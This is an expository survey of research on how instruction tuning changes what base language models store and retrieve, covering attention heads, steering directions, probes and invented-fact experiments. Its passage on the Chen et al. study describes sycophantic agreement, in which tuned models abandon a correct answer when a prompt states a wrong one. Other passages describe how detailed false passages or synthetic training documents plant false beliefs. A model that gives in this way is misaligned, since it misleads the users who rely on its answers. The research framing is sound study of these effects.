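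### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared how base and tuned models choose between a claim in the prompt and conflicting knowledge stored in the model. It tested three model families, each with 3 or 4 billion weights. In the terse version of the test, the prompt said in one sentence that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeated the sentence but stopped before the name of the sport. In the coherent version, the prompt presented basketball as Messi's profession in a short passage with invented details, such as a place in the NBA.

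The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the prompt.

| Model | Terse, base | Terse, tuned | Coherent, base | Coherent, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to follow a bare false statement, but it made little difference when the falsehood came in a detailed passage.

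To see what had changed inside, Pandere and colleagues scored each attention head by how much a small change in its output would move the model between the false answer and the stored one. Some heads mainly pull towards the prompt and others towards memory. They then compared the highest-scoring heads in the base and tuned models with the Jaccard index,

J = (heads on both lists) / (heads on either list).

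If two lists of ten heads share nine, they contain eleven distinct heads, so J is 9/11, or 0.82. J averaged 0.82 for Gemma, 0.74 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. The researchers had decided in advance to count values above 0.6 as gating and values below 0.3 as rewiring, so Qwen barely reaches the threshold for gating.

The links between components changed more. For the 50 most important links, J was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen, so the base and tuned models shared 38, 35 and 28 of the 50. These values depend on the length of the list. J was 0.67 for all three families with the top ten links, and between 0.35 and 0.47 with the top thousand.

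Pandere and colleagues also intervened on the prompt heads and the memory heads, strengthening each set or suppressing it in one of two ways. In all 36 cases, six interventions on each of six models, the model's reliance on the prompt moved in the predicted direction. Suppressing five prompt heads in the base Gemma lowered the rate at which it followed the false statement by 83 percentage points, whereas suppressing five random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average.

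Many of the interventions act on the same heads, so the 36 cases aren't independent evidence. The interventions show that these heads help determine the answer in each model. The overlap between the lists is the evidence that tuning kept the same heads in that role.

Gating could explain why tuning affected only the terse statements. Suppose a bare false statement pulls the base model towards the false answer with a strength of 1.2, and the stored fact pulls it towards the true answer with a strength of 1.0. The model gives the false answer. If tuning weakens the prompt's pull by a quarter, to 0.9, the model gives the true answer. A detailed false passage with a pull of 3.0 would still have a pull of 2.25 after tuning, so the model would still give the false answer.

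The numbers are invented, and the study doesn't show that this is what happened. Pandere and colleagues measured the balance between each head's pull towards the prompt and its pull towards memory, and on average this balance barely changed. But it is a ratio, so it would stay the same if tuning weakened both pulls by the same factor. Patching heads between the base and tuned models would test this more directly, but they leave that to future work.

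### What this means for directing a model by prompt

The change mostly helps a user who wants a stored fact, because a stray false sentence in the prompt is less likely to displace the right answer. But not every false answer that tuning removed was replaced by the right one. The tuned Gemma gave neither the right answer nor the false one on 48 of the 870 terse prompts, whereas the base Gemma always gave one or the other.

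The same change makes it harder for a user to correct the model. Suppose a company moved its headquarters after the model's training ended. If the user mentions the new city in one short sentence, the tuned model may well answer with the old one. A paragraph about the move would probably work better. Someone who wants to mislead the model can use the same method, so tuning offers little protection against a well-written falsehood.

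The experiment only partly resembles a real conversation. The researchers used no chat template, so nothing marked the false statement as coming from a user. No prompt asked the model to accept the statement, so the experiment didn't test instructions such as "assume that Messi plays basketball." The detailed passages also repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with a direct question, so repetition or layout might have mattered more than the invented evidence. Most of the prompts were about athletes.

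Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer example of gating in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They studied multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the prompt states a wrong answer. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one group of attention heads in the earlier layers picks up the stated answer, and another group, from layer 17 onwards, retrieves the answer that the model gives.

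To measure a head's effect, Chen and colleagues replaced its output with its output from a run in which nobody had stated an opinion, and computed

effect = (D_patched − D_opinion) / (D_plain − D_opinion).

Here D is the model's score for its original answer minus its score for the stated answer, calculated separately for the patched run, the run with the opinion and the run without it. An effect of 0 means the replacement did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the original answer's lead. The test for the retrieval heads was similar, but the correct answer had a different letter and there was no stated opinion.

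Tuning barely changed the retrieval heads. Nine of the ten strongest were the same in the base and tuned models, with an average effect of about 0.12 in both. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were also the same, but tuning more than doubled the average effect of the tuned model's ten strongest, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116.

This looks like the opposite of what Pandere and colleagues found, since a stated answer has a stronger influence after tuning. But Chen and colleagues compared the models only on questions where both gave in to the wrong answer, so their figures measure how much of the shift passed through these heads when a model gave in, not how often it did. They also gave the tuned model its chat template and the base model plain text, and a model may treat a claim differently when the template marks it as the user's. A model that registers what the user says more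 strongly is presumably easier to direct and to mislead.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

Tuned models sometimes reply that they don't know, which base models rarely have a reason to do. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that this behaviour depends on a signal that the base model already has. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a hidden state h into a sum of many directions,

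h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

where most of the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on are zero for any given text. Researchers call these directions features, because many of them correspond to something recognisable. The autoencoders in this case had been trained on the base versions of Gemma 2.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. One feature was active mostly on known names of all four kinds, and another mostly on unknown ones. The second feature responded, for instance, to an invented player, Wilson Brown, and to a misspelling of Michael Jordan's name.

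The researchers then changed the strength of these features in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2. When they increased the "unknown" feature, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about names it didn't know. When they prevented the model's weights from writing to that feature's direction, it declined far less often. Increasing the "unknown" feature also made the model claim ignorance about a famous player, and increasing the "known" feature made it invent details about Wilson Brown.

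This works partly through attention heads in the later layers, which carry facts about a player from the name to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. Increasing the "unknown" feature made these heads pay less attention to the name, even when the model knew the player well. The facts were still in the weights, but less of that information reached the end of the prompt.

Chat tuning seems to have connected "I don't know" to a signal that already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. This helps users access what the model knows, because its answers are more informative if it declines to guess when it doesn't know. But tuning can also restrict access by accident if the signal misfires on a name the model knows. The interventions were large, with added amounts around twice the size of the hidden state, though the researchers used random features added at the same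 strength as a baseline. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

### A direction for explaining by analogy

Choosing the form of an answer is part of directing a model, and one form a user might choose is an analogy. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for a direction that controls whether models explain things this way, in seven pairs of base and tuned models. The concepts came from questions people had asked on Reddit, such as how bar codes work. For each of 600 concepts, Xu gave the models one request for a technical explanation and one for an analogy, and then computed

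v = (average hidden state for analogy requests) − (average hidden state for technical requests).

Xu then used v to steer the models while they answered technical requests. At first, strong steering made the models repeat the word "imagine", so Xu removed the part of v that pointed towards that word.

An AI judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 for the quality of the analogy (a), for fluency (f) and for addressing the question (q). Xu combined them as

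score = 3 / (1/a + 1/f + 1/q),

which stays low if any of the three is low. On 300 new concepts, steering raised the tuned Gemma-2 9B from 3.22 to 3.94, while random directions of the same length had no effect. Fifteen human raters agreed moderately well with the judge about the analogies. Simply asking the model for an analogy produced a score of 4.54, so for this tuned model a plain request worked better than intervening on its hidden states.

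The similarity between the base and tuned models' directions varied widely across model families. In the last two columns, 1 means the directions were identical and 0 means they were unrelated. The second-to-last column is for the best-matching pair of layers, and the last column is for the same layer in both models.

| Model | Base, steered | Tuned, steered | Similarity, best pair of layers | Similarity, same layer |
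|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.38 | 3.52 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1.36 | 3.90 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1.88 | 3.87 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2.35 | 3.12 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2.57 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 3.05 | 3.14 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 2.67 | 3.20 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

Xu found the direction in all seven base models. Steering with it did almost nothing at any layer of the Gemma-2 base models, but in the Qwen-2.5 14B base model it worked nearly as well as in the tuned version, with scores of 3.05 and 3.14. Xu attributes the difference to how much instruction data each model had seen. Gemma-2's developers kept such data out of pre-training, while Qwen-2.5's developers included it. On this account, every base model learns the direction from ordinary text, and exposure to instructions connects it to the model's answers.

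The evidence for this idea is weaker than it looks in the table. Subtracting one average from another always gives a direction, and in a base model, v might reflect only that the request contained the word "analogy". The Gemma-2 base models scored about 1.2 for addressing the question, whatever Xu did. With that score, even a perfect analogy in perfect prose would get only 2.4 overall. The models' low scores may therefore show that they don't answer questions, rather than that the direction has no effect. Xu acknowledges that the two explanations are hard to separate.

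A second measure avoids this problem. Xu recorded how far steering shifted the models' next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. It reached 0.094 in the tuned Gemma-2 9B and never exceeded 0.018 in its base model, which supports the claim that the direction is inert in the base model. But it was only 0.004 in the tuned Qwen-2.5 32B, which Xu takes as a sign that the connection is already in place. If a low value can mean either that the connection is missing or that it is complete, we can't use this measure to distinguish the two.

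The near tie between the two versions of Qwen-2.5 14B is also less impressive than it looks, because the figures are scores after steering and don't show how much steering improved them. On the 300 test concepts, the tuned model scored 2.98 without steering and 3.78 with it. Its 3.14 in the comparison comes from a separate set of 100 concepts, but is close to that unsteered score. The two versions may be alike mainly in answering questions competently.

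The similarity figures don't show whether tuning rewires the model or turns up what was there, either. Qwen's directions match almost perfectly when Xu searches for the best pair of layers, but when compared at the same layer, they match no better than Gemma's. Llama has the lowest best-pair similarity, although its base model responded to steering better than Gemma's.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

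Even if Xu's explanation is only partly right, it raises a problem for every study that compares a base model with its tuned version to find out what tuning does. If the developers put requests and responses into the pre-training data, some of the tuning has already happened by the time the base model is finished.

Suppose that training on requests and responses raises the share of plain questions a model answers from 10% to 90%, and that the instruction data in pre-training is enough to produce four-fifths of that gain. The base model will then answer 74% of the questions. A comparison with the tuned version will show a gain of only 16 percentage points from tuning, although training on instructions produced a gain of 80 points across both stages.

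A small difference between such a pair may mean only that developers did the necessary training earlier and called it something else, so it doesn't show that text prediction alone makes a model's content reachable. That earlier training would make the restriction view look better supported than it is, because the base model would seem to have needed no instruction training. It would also make gating look more common, since a base model that has already learned to answer requests should share more components with its tuned version.

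It's hard to say how large this effect is. In the experiments by Pandere and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 had the lowest overlap of the three families in both heads and links, the opposite of what its pre-training would suggest. Xu lists Llama 3.1 as pre-trained on text prediction alone, like Gemma-2, yet the Llama base model was partly steerable. The families also differ in architecture, data and post-training, any of which could matter. A better test would train several copies of one model, varying only the amount of instruction data in pre-training.

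Xu also presents the results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the hypothesis fits the Qwen results better than the Gemma ones. Xu says instruction tuning builds the whole connection between the direction and the answer in Gemma-2. If that is right, tuning taught Gemma-2 more than a format, even if the model learned how to make analogies in pre-training.

### Heads, links and neurons

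Whether tuning seems to gate or rewire a model depends a lot on which parts researchers compare. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that, in models with 1 to 32 billion weights, supervised tuning changed the final layers most and the middle layers, from 20% to 80% of the way through, only a little. But the layers that ordinary tuning changes most are evidently not always the most useful ones to change, since training only middle layers made one model up to 10.2% better on the GSM8K maths problems than standard LoRA did.

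The most important attention heads mostly stay the same after tuning, and so do a majority of the most important links. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. Base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B shared about 65% of their most important links for this effect. As a Jaccard index, that is just under 0.5, in the same range as the links in Pandere and colleagues' study, so the two results are consistent.

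The overlap is much lower among single neurons. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) found that two small models shared only 8% to 29% of their 200 most important neurons with their base versions, depending on the task.

A model has far more neurons than heads, and when hundreds of neurons are close to the cut-off for a list of the most important ones, small changes in strength can replace much of the list. Suppose the list ends at the 200th neuron, which has an importance of 1.00, and the 201st has 0.99. If tuning weakens the 200th by 2%, they swap places and the overlap falls, although almost nothing has changed. Several neurons may also do similar jobs, so one can replace another without changing what the layer as a whole contributes. A low overlap between neurons is therefore compatible with gating at the level of heads.

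Tuning appears to change the model less when the measure includes all the neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tracks the importance of every neuron in two models that use only some of their feed-forward blocks for each token. The typical correlation in neuron importance between the base model and the version with supervised tuning was 0.97 in one model and 0.85 in the other. In the later stages of post-training, it was above 0.99. Supervised tuning therefore accounted for most of the post-training change in neuron importance. In the second model, it altered the neurons' ranking more than either of the two preceding pre-training steps that the paper measured.

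These overlaps don't show whether the shared parts still have the same function. To test this, Owusu and colleagues kept a small set of links as they were in a run without the irrelevant number, replaced everything else with activity from a run with the number, and measured how much of the number's effect on the answer disappeared. For low numbers in the base Qwen model, keeping the 5% of links that mattered most in that model removed 92% of the effect. Keeping the 5% that mattered most in the tuned model removed only 29%, although the two sets shared about two-thirds of their links. For high numbers, links chosen from one model often worked well in the other.

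Within a single model, the links for low and high numbers overlapped only slightly more, at 66% to 71%, yet the two sets worked nearly equally well. A count of shared links doesn't show whether the remaining links matter, because a third of the links can evidently be dispensable in one comparison and essential in another.

Components that matter in a base model can also matter much less after tuning. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) had models sort words into living and non-living things, with each word appearing four times. Repetition made base models much more confident of the right answer, largely because of attention heads that attended to the word's earlier appearances. Switching off the ten most relevant heads cut this gain by 62% in the base Llama 3 8B and by 67% in the base Qwen 2.5 7B. In the tuned versions, the same kind of intervention cut it by only 4% and 7%.

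The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the tuned models had gained less from repetition to begin with and were given the task in a chat template. But most tuned models still attended to the earlier appearances more than chance would predict. The lookup apparently still worked, and some later part of the processing made less use of its result. Ren and Wang can't say which part that is, or which stage of post-training produced it. The result is a reason not to assume that a component which survives tuning still controls the answer.

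## Whether a model learns how to be asked separately from what it knows

Instruction tuning can give users access to everything a model stores only if the model learns to answer requests about facts the tuning data never mentioned. This is hard to check in an ordinary model. If it completes "The capital of X is" correctly but fails when the request has another form, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may not have learned to answer that form of request. Its training text is usually too large and mixed to tell which.

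In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem by inventing facts and, at different times, teaching a model those facts and how to retrieve them.

### The same new facts after different training

Jang and colleagues made up 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a base model with 410 million weights, in two stages.

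Stage one used 1,000 of the pairs. One copy was trained on each pair in five forms: a statement ("The capital of A is B"), a label ("Capital of A: B"), an instruction ("Name the capital of A: B"), a question with its answer, and a short dialogue. The other copy was trained on the same pairs only as statements, with the same total amount of text.

In stage two, both copies were trained identically on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as statements, with each new fact appearing about eleven times. If the copies differ in how well they recall these facts, the difference must come from stage one, before either was trained on the new countries.

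The researchers tested 300 of the new facts with eight requests, each ending just before the capital. The table gives the share of capitals each copy produced correctly, averaged over eight runs.

| Request | Trained on statements only | Trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "I know that the capital of X is" | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
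| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies recalled the new facts almost perfectly from statements. When the request looked like an item in a list, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained on statements never gave the right capital, while the other copy nearly always did. The copy trained on statements still scored 0.0% after four times as much training on the new facts, so weak learning of those facts doesn't explain its failure.

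This is good evidence that a model can learn how to answer a kind of request before it learns the facts. But the list request, though neither stage used it, is just the stage-one label with a hyphen in front. "X capital:" and "X's capital is" share no two neighbouring tokens with any of the five training forms, and the gains on them were small. The skill carried over to new countries much better than to new wordings. It has to carry over to both to be useful, since an ordinary user may well type "X's capital is".

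### Learning to answer from wrong answers

The facts in stage one didn't have to be true. In one version, Jang and colleagues paired every country with another country's capital. In another, they taught currencies instead of capitals. They then gave all the models the same training on the new capitals as before, and averaged accuracy over the two requests "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:".

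| Stage one | Average accuracy on the new capitals |
|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.2% |
| Correct capitals in five forms | 98.5% |
| Currencies | 94.4% |
| Wrong capitals | 68.1% |

The version with wrong capitals used only the label form and a different amount of text, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model learns less from wrong answers.

Kung and Peng took a similar result with wrong worked examples as a sign that tuned models learn only the format. Here the model had learned the new capitals from statements but lacked the format, and practice with wrong capitals after a colon let it produce the right ones in that position. So learning only the format can also give a model access to facts it has already learned.

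The model needed little practice with the five forms. In another experiment, the researchers left the extra forms out of stage one and instead wrote some of the new facts in all five forms during stage two. With 5% of the facts written this way, the model answered the list request correctly for 38.1% of the facts it had seen only as statements. With 20%, it answered 74.4% correctly. Rewording 5% of the facts as other statements raised accuracy to only 0.3%, so varying the wording of statements wasn't enough.

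### The hidden state before the answer

The last words of a request mattered most. The copy trained on statements got 0.0% on "- Capital of X:" but 94.8% on "- Capital of X is". Adding 30 unrelated tokens before the requests made little difference. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at the hidden state at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state.

Replacing the list request's context state with the one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A context state taken from a statement about a different country restored 95.1%, and one from a statement about a currency restored 94.6%. The replacement state therefore can't have supplied the capital itself, so it changed whether the model retrieved a capital it had already learned.

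Much of this effect comes from a single direction. The researchers computed

u = (average context state for "The value of X is") − (average context state for "The value of X:"),

and added it to the context state h of the list request:

h′ = h + s · u/‖u‖.

Here s is the length of the average difference between the context states for statements and for list requests. Accuracy on the list request rose from 0.0% to 92.1%, although the prompts used to compute u don't mention capitals. Adding the whole average difference restored 94.5%, but adding it with u removed restored only 1.0%.

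A user could get the same result by typing "is", because u is the difference between ending a request with "is" and ending it with a colon. In the earliest layer, replacing the context state is exactly the same as changing the last token. But by layer 6, a state from "The weather today is" restored only 1.8%, while one from a statement about a country's currency restored 75.7%. The useful state at that depth seems to carry more than the word "is", something like "a property of the thing just named comes next".

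### Changing the state only during learning

In the copy trained on five forms, the context states for lists and statements stayed similar through the later layers, while in the other copy they diverged. This suggests that training on several forms works by making their context states more alike, so that a fact learned in one form is available in the others.

To test this, Jang and colleagues took the copy that had seen only statements in stage one and trained it on the usual sentences about the new capitals. In some sentences, they shifted the model's state just before the capital towards its average state for a list, a label or a question. They left the other sentences unshifted. After training, they tested the model on "The capital of X:" without shifting its state.

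| Model | No shift in training | Random shift | Shift towards another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

The training sentences were identical in all three conditions, and none showed a new capital after a colon. The state a model is in when it learns a fact therefore affects which requests can retrieve that fact later. This is stronger evidence than the earlier replacements provided, since they changed the model only while it was answering.

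The researchers didn't use the test request to compute the shift, but the three forms they used all end in a colon, like the test request. The result again shows transfer to a new wording with a familiar ending. In Qwen, even a random shift helped a lot, so part of the benefit may come from learning facts in more varied states.

### When the facts come first

Jang and colleagues taught the model how to answer before they taught it the facts, whereas an assistant mostly learns the facts first. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had already studied that order in *Physics of Language Models* and found that tuning a model after it has learned the facts sometimes fails to make it able to answer questions about them.

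"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1, Knowledge Storage and Extraction" describes small models trained from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. The models were then tuned on questions about half the people and tested on the other half. With one biography per person, a model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in varied wording and order, it answered 96.6% correctly. With a single biography per person, it reached 86.6% if the questions about the first half were included in pre-training instead of coming later.

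Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe applied right after the person's name identified the employer only about 2% of the time, while a probe applied just before the employer's name was right almost every time. The model had apparently linked the employer to everything earlier in the biography, such as the birth date and university, rather than to the person, and a question gives only the name. When the model was trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe could read nearly all the facts as soon as the name appeared.

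This limits the access view, because instruction tuning can't easily give users access to a fact that the model has linked to the wrong thing. The facts that Jang and colleagues taught were probably easier to recover. Each sentence named one country and one capital, so the model had little else to link the capital to, and adding one direction was enough to recover most of the capitals. A model could plausibly learn to make a similar change during later tuning, though Jang and colleagues didn't test that.

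Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings, so a tuned model should have less trouble answering questions about them. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one biography, so the same effect should help with obscure facts. But it may not help enough, since Calderon and colleagues found that even frontier models often fail to recall rare facts they have stored.

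*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) connects these results to the context state. The study taught facts about invented people to three pre-trained models with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights. Recall was more than 38 percentage points higher when biographies and questions were mixed in training than when the biographies were taught first, although both methods stored the facts. For one type of fact in the Llama model, the hidden states for the biography and the question closely matched for 76% of people after mixed training, but for only 20% after separate training.

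*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that, for very simple models and under certain conditions, tuning can make stored facts accessible without revisiting each one, as long as it covers enough of the sentence patterns in which the model learned them. With too little coverage, the model can still fail to produce facts it has stored.

### Practising questions before reading the articles

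The invented facts came in short, regular sentences. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead used the opening sections of real Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which Llama 2 had mostly not seen. They compared several orders of training by asking questions about 256 of these articles. The practice questions and practice articles in the table were about other films.

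| Order of training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| New articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| New and practice articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Practice questions, then new articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions together with their articles, then new articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

The best version of the training for the 7B model started with the practice questions alone and then added their articles. It brought the model to 48.1% correct. The original 7B model got 72.2% correct with the relevant article in the prompt, so the trained model still failed to recall a lot of what the articles contained.

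Giving the model practice questions before the new articles is the closest match to what Jang and colleagues did. It raised accuracy by only one percentage point in the smaller model and eight in the larger one. One likely reason is that Llama 2 could already answer questions, so it had little to learn from practice on questions alone.

The big improvement came from pairing questions with the articles that answered them. When the researchers repeated each question several times before its article, the 7B model scored 38.2%, compared with 27.2% when the article came first. The model seems to have learned to store an article's facts so that later questions could retrieve them, as Jiang and colleagues had predicted. With real text, learning to answer questions may therefore be hard to separate from learning to store facts.

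This skill carried over to other subjects. After practice on articles and questions that weren't about films, the 7B model correctly answered 36.9% of the film questions, compared with 23.6% when the practice questions came last.

### From small models to assistants

Jang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with somewhat larger models. After training on statements only, Pythia-1.4B answered 4.0% of the list requests and Llama-3.2-1B 4.8%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3%. When stage one included five forms, all three reached 99.7%. Qwen had evidently learned something about such requests already, perhaps from the instruction data in its pre-training.

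*Olmo 3* reports that 5.0% of the tokens in the model's middle stage of training came from the Flan collection of instruction data, and 1.1% from a set made for supervised tuning. A current base model has therefore probably been trained on many forms of request before instruction tuning, which fits the results of response-only training. The jump from 0.0% to 97.7% shows that a model can learn how to be asked separately from what it knows, but it probably greatly overstates how much a modern model still has to learn about being asked during instruction tuning.

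The experiment also tested only requests for a single short fact, which are a small part of what users ask of an assistant. It doesn't show whether a model can learn separately to follow instructions about which content to give or how to present it.

Experiments with much larger models give mixed results. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about events in 2024. It then answered only 11% of exam-style questions about them correctly, though it had certainly already learned to answer questions. In a more controlled comparison, training on questions with answers worked better than training on articles, even when the test was filling in a gap in an article. This suggests that the model had stored the facts from the articles poorly, in which case a general ability to answer questions doesn't help much.

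Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had much more success with the tuned Llama 3.3 70B. For each false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, they trained the model on 40,000 varied documents that treated it as true. The model then used the claim in tasks that looked nothing like the documents, including writing code for a smart oven. This would be expected if the ways of asking that a tuned model already responds to also work for facts it learns later. But the researchers didn't compare this model with an untuned one, and few real facts appear in 40,000 different documents.

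A model can also get worse at producing answers while keeping the facts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on TriviaQA, which requires the model to write its own answers, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its score on multiple-choice questions about other subjects stayed at about 65%. When given a prompt with four worked examples, the tuned model correctly answered 90% of a set of 300 TriviaQA questions that it had got right before tuning and wrong afterwards.

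Some of these failures presumably wouldn't have mattered to a user, because the answer would still have told them what they wanted to know. TriviaQA's marking required an exact match, and 77% of the 300 answers failed because they were too long or in the wrong format.

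## How much of what a tuned model stores it gives when asked

A tuned model has learned to answer many forms of request, but it still fails to give some of the facts it stores. To measure the shortfall, researchers need one test of what a model stores and another of what it gives when asked. The result depends a good deal on how they define "stores" and "gives".

### Ranking answers the model rarely gives

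Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a single measure for both. They collect many candidate answers to a question, score each one, and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Suppose the candidates for the Boardwalk question are "Oasis", "the band Oasis", "The Smiths", "Blur" and "Pulp". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives six pairs. If "Oasis" scores highest, followed by "The Smiths" and then "the band Oasis", only one pair is in the wrong order, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

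The scores can be external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model writes the answer, and another adjusts this for the answer's length. A third is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe of the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the proposed answer. If K is higher with the internal score than with any external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

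The tests covered tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions that asked whom someone had married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, or which label represented a musician. The candidates for each question were 1,000 sampled answers, the model's most direct answer, and the correct answer if it was missing. The probe gave the highest K for every model and type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's, so 0.50 by that score would typically be about 0.70 by the probe. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

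One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. For two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, K was 0.375 using these probabilities, 0.625 using Gemma's judgments of whether each answer was true or false, and 1 using the probe. Gemma never wrote the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts.

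Perfect knowledge in this sense doesn't require much confidence. The probe's score estimates the probability that an answer is correct, and the probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. If it had been used to accept or reject each answer separately, it would have rejected both. It ranked them first because the wrong answers scored even lower.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. On 7.2% of all questions, the model's probability of writing that answer was also below 1%.

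A user can't easily get these answers by asking repeatedly. Using the probe to choose from the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the samples, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions, which gives it an advantage over the external scores. They removed questions that overlapped with the test, so it can't have just learned the answers, but it could have learned what correct answers tend to look like. The correct answers in its training set all matched the dataset's wording, while the incorrect ones came from sampling at a setting that makes a model's output more erratic. A probe that learned to give tidy names in the dataset's style higher scores would also score the correct answers that the researchers later added by hand more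 highly. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since most of the incorrect test answers came from less erratic sampling and should also have been ordinary names.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested more directly whether probes detect something specific to a model. They trained probes to predict whether a tuned model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model. For two of three models, another model's states worked about as well on factual questions, partly because the models were both right or both wrong about 80% of the time. On questions where only one of the two models was right, probes of the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths.

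A probe can detect a model's own knowledge, but much of its success may come from recognising which questions are hard. Gekhman and colleagues' measure avoids that problem by comparing answers to the same question, though its results could still reflect general cues about which answers are plausible.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

Calderon and colleagues measured both storage and recall from the models' answers instead of using probes, so they could include models whose weights aren't public. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question.

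A model could pass the storage test either by completing the original passage or by answering a direct question placed after it. The researchers allowed the second option because tuned models may try to answer a question rather than continue a text. Recall meant passing all four questions, two in each direction, without the passage. The researchers tested recall with and without thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate text before answering. They tested storage only without thinking, so that a model couldn't reason its way to a fact it had not stored.

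The strongest models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the facts directly, and 11% to 12% even with thinking. Newer models have since replaced these models.

Making a model larger helped more with storage than with recall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model didn't store fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. Failures to recall stored facts became more common, reaching as much as 40% when models answered without thinking first.

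The definitions make the gap between storage and recall larger than a user would notice. A fact counts as stored after one success, but as recalled only if the model passes all four questions. If a model passed each question for 95% of the facts it stored, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four for only 81%. Real failures surely overlap more, but the strict rule still lowers the score. When Calderon and colleagues counted only questions in the same direction as the source text, which is closer to what many users need, GPT-5 still recalled only 82.9% of the facts it stored.

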